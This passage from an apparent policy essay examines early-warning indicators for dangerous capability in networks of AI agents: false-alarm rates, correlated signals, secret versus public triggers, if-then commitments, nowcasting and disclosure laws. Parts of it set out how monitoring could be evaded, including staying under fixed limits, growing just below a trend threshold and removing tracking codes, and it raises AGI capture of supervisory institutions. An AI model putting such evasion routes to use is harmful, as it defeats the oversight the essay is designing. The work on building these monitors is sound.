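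This is a convincing argument for acting before the cause is known, but finding the cause still seems worthwhile because the remedy depends on it. If one model is responsible, its developer can restrict or withdraw it. If the cause is cheaper access, limits on accounts or hacking tools may help more. If the ability comes from the connections between agents, the service that routes work among them might be a better target, since it could replace any model that a developer withdrew.

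The suspension of Fable 5 shows how quickly developers can replace one model with another. In the three days before the suspension, Fable 5 was named in 82.3% of the affected developers' pull requests that Hua could match to a Claude model. During the suspension, its share fell to 0.9%, Opus 4.8's rose to 74.6%, and the developers opened slightly more pull requests a day than they had before Fable 5's release. These were individual developers, but a network of agents that chooses its models automatically could switch even faster.

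If agents depend on people for certain steps, the marketplace that supplies those people may be the easiest place to intervene. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings for fraudulent accounts and identity checks, among other abuses. Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. Restricting the best model would not stop a weaker agent from posting the same listings.

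The cause also affects when to expect the next increase. Growth from single models should mostly follow new releases, but a better system for coordinating existing agents could raise capability between releases. A government that wrongly blamed one model might suspend it, see no fall in attacks, and conclude that restrictions on AI don't work.

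## Could the signals be combined into a reliable warning?

A combination of indicators might give a better warning than any one of them, because they have different weaknesses. For example, payments between agents appear on a public ledger within seconds but are easy to fake, while payroll records are hard to fake but take years to show a clear effect.

| Indicators | Timeliness | Noise | Coverage | Cost of manipulation |
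|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | AI companies see changes within hours but publish them weeks or months later | High: new users, products and classifiers all move the figures | One company's customers | Low for the company that publishes them |
| Job and output statistics | Days to months to publish, but years for a clear effect | High: interest rates, schooling, hiring slumps | Most of the economy, in national surveys | High for payroll records, low for the reasons firms give for layoffs |
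| Completed work | Hours for merged code, months for tests built from paid jobs | Moderate: graders differ, and people choose which jobs to try | Mostly software and freelance projects | High if an independent client pays, low if sellers choose which jobs to list |
| Payments between agents | Seconds | Very high: about 85% of x402 payments on Base were fictitious or internal | Mostly small purchases of online services | About a quarter of a cent per payment |
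| Tokens and web traffic | Minutes for operators, irregular for the public | High: prices, retries, longer reasoning | Very wide, including work inside companies | Low |
| Computing capacity | Months | Low as an upper limit, high as a measure of use | Nearly all large-scale AI | High, because chips are expensive |
| AI companies' internal figures | Possibly months ahead of public data | Moderate to high: waiting time, staff incentives | A few companies that do most frontier research | Low, because outsiders can't check most of the evidence |
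| Interest rates and share prices | Daily | Very high | The whole economy, as investors see it | High |

### Most alarms would be false

Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that agents working together gain a dangerous new ability, such as carrying out a large cyberattack from start to finish. An indicator goes off in 95% of the months when this happens and in 5% of the months when it doesn't. Over 10,000 months, the event happens 100 times, and the indicator goes off in 95 of those months. It also goes off in 495 of the other 9,900 months. So 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct.

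A second, equally accurate indicator helps only if it makes its mistakes in different months:

| Rule | Events caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 9,900 quiet months | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Two must agree, and their errors are independent | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Two must agree, and a fifth of each one's false alarms have a shared cause | 90 | 115 | 44% |
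| Two must agree, and all their errors coincide | 95 | 495 | 16% |

Even a modest overlap removes much of the benefit. Requiring agreement between independent indicators also raises the number of missed events from 5 to 10.

An alarm that is right 16% of the time can still be useful if the response is cheap. A $1 million investigation is worthwhile if it would avert more than about $6 million of damage whenever the alarm is real. If the alarm is right 78% of the time, averting $1.3 million is enough. A weak alarm can therefore justify urgent phone calls and requests for data even when it doesn't justify closing a marketplace.

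The 1% is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. A single indicator's alarm would be right half the time if the monthly chance were 5%, but about 2% of the time if it were 0.1%. Two officials with different views of AI risk could therefore reasonably react differently to the same alarm.

Nobody knows the 95% or the 5% for any real indicator either. Researchers could estimate the false-alarm rate from past months in which nothing dangerous happened. The x402 payment count, for example, would probably have given a false alarm in November 2025 because of fictitious payments. But two years of monthly data would give only a rough estimate. An indicator with no false alarms in 24 quiet months could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 12%.

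The share of real events that an indicator would catch is harder to estimate, because there are no past events to test the indicator on. Sarma and colleagues describe the same problem for forecasts of AGI, which nobody can score until AGI arrives. They add that forecasters who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. An indicator that reliably detects new model releases might likewise miss a network of agents that improves between releases.

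### Which indicators make the same mistakes?

Several of the indicators look separate but share a source of error:

- **Claude's traffic and judgement.** The Anthropic Economic Index, observed exposure and the measure weighted by success all use conversations that Claude sorted into tasks. The R&D Automation Index uses different records, but Claude judges those too. A new version of Claude that labels more work as automated could raise all four.
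- **The 2023 exposure ratings.** Both the payroll study and observed exposure rely on them.
- **The Base ledger.** Chainalysis, Bitquery and academic researchers all count payments on the same blockchain, so one operator moving money in circles can inflate all their totals.
- **Model releases.** A better model can raise time horizons, completed freelance projects, Codex use and agent hours inside AI companies within a few months.

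In the last case, the indicators may all correctly show that AI has improved, but they would still give a false alarm about *collective* capability if one better model caused all of the changes.

Expert judgement can't fully correct for shared errors. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their mistakes may coincide too. They still conclude that comparing several imperfect signals is better than searching for one definitive measure. That seems right, provided that whoever combines the signals counts indicators with a shared source as a single signal.

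Payroll records and freelance projects accepted by human evaluators are a better pair, since they have different owners, data and judges. But they respond at different speeds. An insurer may stop recruiting trainees a year after AI agents learn to settle claims, so a rule that requires both indicators to move in the same month would almost never trigger a warning. The rule would have to allow a gap of perhaps a year, and by then the warning might be too late. The most independent indicators are often independent because they measure different stages of a slow process, so requiring them to agree tends to delay the warning.

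### Fixed limits, trends and secret rules

The simplest alarm goes off when a figure passes a fixed limit, such as a million payments between agents in a day. Anyone can understand the limit and check whether the total has passed it. But a fixed limit goes out of date quickly when the figure is growing. Token totals had been growing about tenfold a year, so an alarm set at ten times today's total would go off within about a year even if nothing unusual happened.

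A fixed limit is also easy to avoid. Tomašev and colleagues predict that agents will stay just under such limits, as some people already do. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to avoid a report.

A trend-based rule instead detects an unusual change. A well-known example from economics is the Sahm rule, which signals a recession when the three-month average of US unemployment rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed it as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It would have identified every US recession since 1970 in its early months. In summer 2024, however, unemployment reached the threshold without a recession, partly because many more people had started looking for work. The rule was based on half a century of data, far more than is available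 for any AI indicator.

Operators can evade trend-based rules too, by growing just slowly enough to stay under the threshold. If the alarm goes off when activity doubles within a month, an operator whose activity grows by 90% a month never triggers it, yet reaches 47 times the original level after six months. Adding a fixed limit to the trend rule would catch this operator but would also produce more false alarms.

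Tomašev and colleagues propose trigger conditions that are secret and change over time. Much as in a financial audit, agents in the market wouldn't know how the monitoring works. An alarm would first lead to mild measures, such as higher transaction costs or slower access for the agents involved, and only in serious cases to a pause of all non-essential activity. Overseers would then analyse what had happened before letting the market fully resume.

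Secrecy makes evasion harder, but it also stops the public from checking the people who run the alarm. An official could quietly raise a limit to avoid an embarrassing shutdown or lower it to harm a company's competitor. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or even a patchwork AGI, might capture the central institutions that supervise an agent market. Secret rules would make capture harder to notice.

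Tax authorities offer a partial solution. US tax law is public, but the Internal Revenue Service keeps secret the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit. Similarly, a regulator could publish what it measures and how it may respond, and keep only the numerical limits secret. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each set of limits on the day they take effect. When it released the limits a year later, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that they had not been altered.

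The argument for keeping a warning rule secret applies mainly to payments, web traffic and other figures that an agent can easily influence. No agent is likely to manipulate the payroll records of millions of workers, so a rule based on employment can be made public with little loss of reliability.

### Should an alarm commit anyone to act?

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams, reached the top of benchmarks meant to last for years, and spread to consumers remarkably fast, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that suitable thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would use indicators for continuing assessment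 instead, in five areas:

- reasoning on unfamiliar problems;
- the automation of AI research;
- economic usefulness;
- investment in computing;
- abilities relevant to national security.

They want explicit triggers for *reassessing* plans, however. Their examples are AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI "substantially" automating more than half of AI research. METR's 27-hour time horizon is less than four working days, so the first trigger has probably not been met. At METR's doubling rate, public models would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about six months. Even then, they would succeed on only half of such tasks, and the trigger doesn't specify how often AI has to succeed.

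The second trigger is even less clear. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development but was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it. Depending on what "substantially" means, the company was either about halfway to the threshold or far beyond it. This supports Sarma and colleagues' point that people argue about a threshold when AI reaches it, and shows why the wording needs to be settled beforehand.

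The same uncertainty is a reason to commit to responses in advance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments", in which an AI developer promises a specific response if a model reaches a defined capability level. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological weapons, the developer would tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), such commitments settle who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when action will be needed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that they needn't slow AI development while their conditions are unmet, apart from the cost of the tests.

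Past inaction is weaker evidence against trip wires than Sarma and colleagues suggest. No government had promised to act if a model passed the bar exam, so their inaction doesn't show that they would break such a promise. Some thresholds have had consequences when developers made commitments about them. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

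Developers' commitments are poorly suited to networks of agents. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that the companies have clear triggers, named decision-makers and firm promises to withhold a model if safeguards are missing, but that these arrangements operate only within each company and treat each type of hazard separately. If 40 agents running on five companies' models carried out a cyberattack together, each company might test its own model, find it below the threshold and correctly conclude that it had kept its promise.

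Companies can also change their promises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that they write their own commitments, choose how to evaluate them and revise them unilaterally. Under its policy, Anthropic may lower required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. That is understandable in a race, but it makes a commitment least dependable when several companies are reaching the same capability.

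Governments can put a trigger into law instead. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October. It would raise the maximum duration of unemployment benefits from the usual 26 weeks to 52 once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%. Nobody would have to prove that AI had caused the job losses, which is difficult. The trigger would be very late as a warning, but that matters less for paying benefits, because people need the money after they lose their jobs.

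An automatic response makes most sense when it takes little effort and is easy to reverse. For example, a rule could require AI companies, payment firms and a government agency to exchange specified data within two days of an alarm. People who had seen those data would then decide whether to suspend a model. This would answer most of Sarma and colleagues' objections because officials would still judge the circumstances, but nobody could quietly ignore an alarm.

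### How economists combine early data

Economists face a similar problem when they want to know how the economy is doing now. Figures for employment, retail sales and factory output come out on different dates, before the first official estimate of GDP. Economists combine these figures to estimate current GDP, which is called nowcasting.

A common method assumes that the indicators share one underlying cause, the state of the economy. Each indicator can be written as

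*x* = *λf* + *e*,

where *x* is the indicator's movement, *f* is the underlying state, *λ* is how strongly the indicator responds to it, and *e* is everything else that affects the indicator. A computer estimates *f* from whatever figures are available and updates it as more arrive. Only surprises change the estimate. If the model expected factory output to rise by 0.3% and it rises by 0.3%, the nowcast stays the same. If output rises by 0.5%, the model multiplies the 0.2-point surprise by a weight based on how closely factory output has followed GDP in the past.

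A combined estimate gives noisier indicators less weight. Suppose completed jobs imply that agents' useful work grew by 10% last month, with a typical error of 2 percentage points, and token totals imply 20%, with a typical error of 6. If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to one divided by the square of the typical error, so completed jobs count nine times as much. The combined estimate is (9 × 10 + 20) / 10 = 11%, with a typical error of 1.9 points. If the token figure arrives three weeks earlier, the estimate starts near 20% and falls to 11% when the completed-jobs figure arrives.

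Much of this would carry over to AI. The method can handle missing figures and different publication dates, and it shows which new figure changed the estimate and by how much. It also subtracts normal growth, so a 20% monthly rise in token use would not cause alarm if that were about the usual rate.

The main obstacle is that nobody publishes an official figure for ecosystem-wide capability to check a combined signal against. Economists can check their nowcasts against GDP figures when those appear, and decades of GDP figures show which indicators deserve the most weight. Without such a record for capability, a statistical method would still find whatever the indicators have in common, but that might only reflect new AI models or wider use.

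Researchers could supply the missing figure by rerunning a sample of the networks' jobs with the best single agent every quarter. They could then use the faster indicators to predict the next quarter's result. If they began in 2027, they would have only 12 results by the end of 2029, which is very few for estimating the weights of even three or four indicators. Monthly experiments on smaller samples would help, but each result would be less precise.

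Nowcasts also tend to fail when conditions change abruptly. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York suspended its GDP nowcast from 2021 to 2023 because the pandemic had made the data too volatile for its model. A sudden jump in what networks of agents can do might break the usual relationships between indicators in the same way. The people running a warning system should therefore investigate any large, unexplained disagreement between its indicators instead of averaging it away.

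### Who has the data?

AI companies have the best records of what agents do, and they decide what to publish. Sarma and colleagues think these companies are best placed to track the automation of AI research, but describe a collective-action problem. A company that publishes such figures alone may help its competitors or attract regulators' attention, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on common measures through industry commitments or government-organised information-sharing.

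Some proposals would require disclosure. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies. A month later, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the US government a closer view of AI's role in developing new models. The second proposal would be more useful for early warning if it produced regular figures, since internal data may show changes before public data does.

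Legislators have acted faster on jobs. Giella (2026) reviewed state laws and a federal bill on 3 December in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) covers a second federal bill, and National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) describes the most ambitious state measure, the AI Labor Information Act.

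| Measure | What employers or agencies would report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Whether AI contributed to a mass layoff | In use since 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether job cuts are connected to AI or other new technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Whether AI is responsible for mass layoffs, with a quarterly state summary | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |
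| New York AI Labor Information Act | AI's yearly effect on hiring, layoffs, hours and tasks | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | AI-related layoffs, for a public report | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026, not passed |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (federal) | New survey questions, voluntary company data, AI's role in mass layoffs | Introduced in December 2025, Senate hearing in July 2026 |

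Layoff notices have an unusual advantage as an early signal because employers generally have to file them at least 60 days before a mass layoff. But in the first year of New York's rule, no employer cited AI. Over roughly the same period, Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 announced US job cuts in 2026 for which employers gave AI as a reason, 2.6 times as many as by the same point in 2025. The figures cover different areas and kinds of layoff, but the contrast suggests that employers are more willing to mention AI to investors than on a government form. Giella quotes an employment lawyer who says the question is "only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance on what counts and whether employers must answer.

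The AI Labor Information Act would collect much more, including changes in hiring that don't lead to layoffs. It would cover listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported in early September that lawmakers were urging Governor Kathy Hochul to act on the bill, but she seems not to have made a decision by early December.

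The act has two weaknesses as an early warning. Reports for the previous year would be due on 1 March, so the state would learn of a change in January about 14 months later, when time horizons would have grown about fifteenfold at METR's rate. The penalties are also light. Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* explains that a company could be fined up to $500 a day for a late report, or about $180,000 a year, and that the state could waive the fine if the company files within 90 days of being warned.

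Better official surveys might help more than asking employers to explain their decisions. At the July hearing on the PREPARE Act, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center proposed linking firms' survey answers about AI to their hiring and wages. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, which wasn't possible in the payroll study. Palagashvili also suggested adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions, without which two states could report very different numbers for the same change.

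None of these job measures would identify agents. Laws on automated identities have mostly protected people from deception. A California law in force since 2019, for example, bars companies from using undisclosed bots to mislead people into buying something. When one agent buys from another, there may be no person to mislead. The permanent identities that Tomašev and colleagues propose would go much further by tying every agent to a legal owner, including agents created by other agents.

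The organisations with the data are often not the ones that can act. A statistical agency may notice that insurers have stopped hiring but has no power over the insurers' AI agents. An AI company can withdraw its model but sees only its own part of a network. A payment firm can block an account within seconds but may not know whether it belongs to an agent. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that states should be able to verify and enforce developers' commitments. For networks, states would also need to reach agreements with payment firms and the services that route work between models before an alarm.

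### Privacy, secrecy and what remains invisible

To follow a job across companies, someone has to connect their records, and those records can reveal a lot. If an insurer's agent sends a claim to a medical agent, the link alone may show that the customer was injured. Competitors with a full map of such links would also learn which suppliers the insurer uses and how much it pays them.

One solution is to share the links without the content. If agents passed a random code along with each job, a trusted organisation could receive only the codes, the dates and the broad type of work. It could count how many jobs passed between companies and how long the chains were. The codes might still identify a customer if someone combined them with other data, so the organisation would need to strictly limit access and delete old records.

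To protect confidentiality, statistical agencies typically publish totals and withhold any figure based on so few firms that readers could work out what each had reported. But a new ability is likely to appear first in a small number of firms, and a rule that withholds figures for fewer than ten would hide a network of nine. To catch such a network, the agency's own analysts would have to search the unpublished data and be allowed to raise an alarm without naming the firms.

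Outside experts can also examine secret evidence on the public's behalf, as METR did at Anthropic, but Anthropic decided how much of the reasoning to release. A law could give that decision to a regulator, though companies would probably share less with evaluators if they expected publication.

Even generous access would leave large gaps. People can run open models on their own computers without reporting to anyone, foreign companies may be outside a government's reach, and criminals would remove the codes from their jobs. The data would therefore cover an ordinary insurer better than a group planning an attack, and a warning system built on them would detect changes in legitimate business more reliably than the misuse many people fear most.
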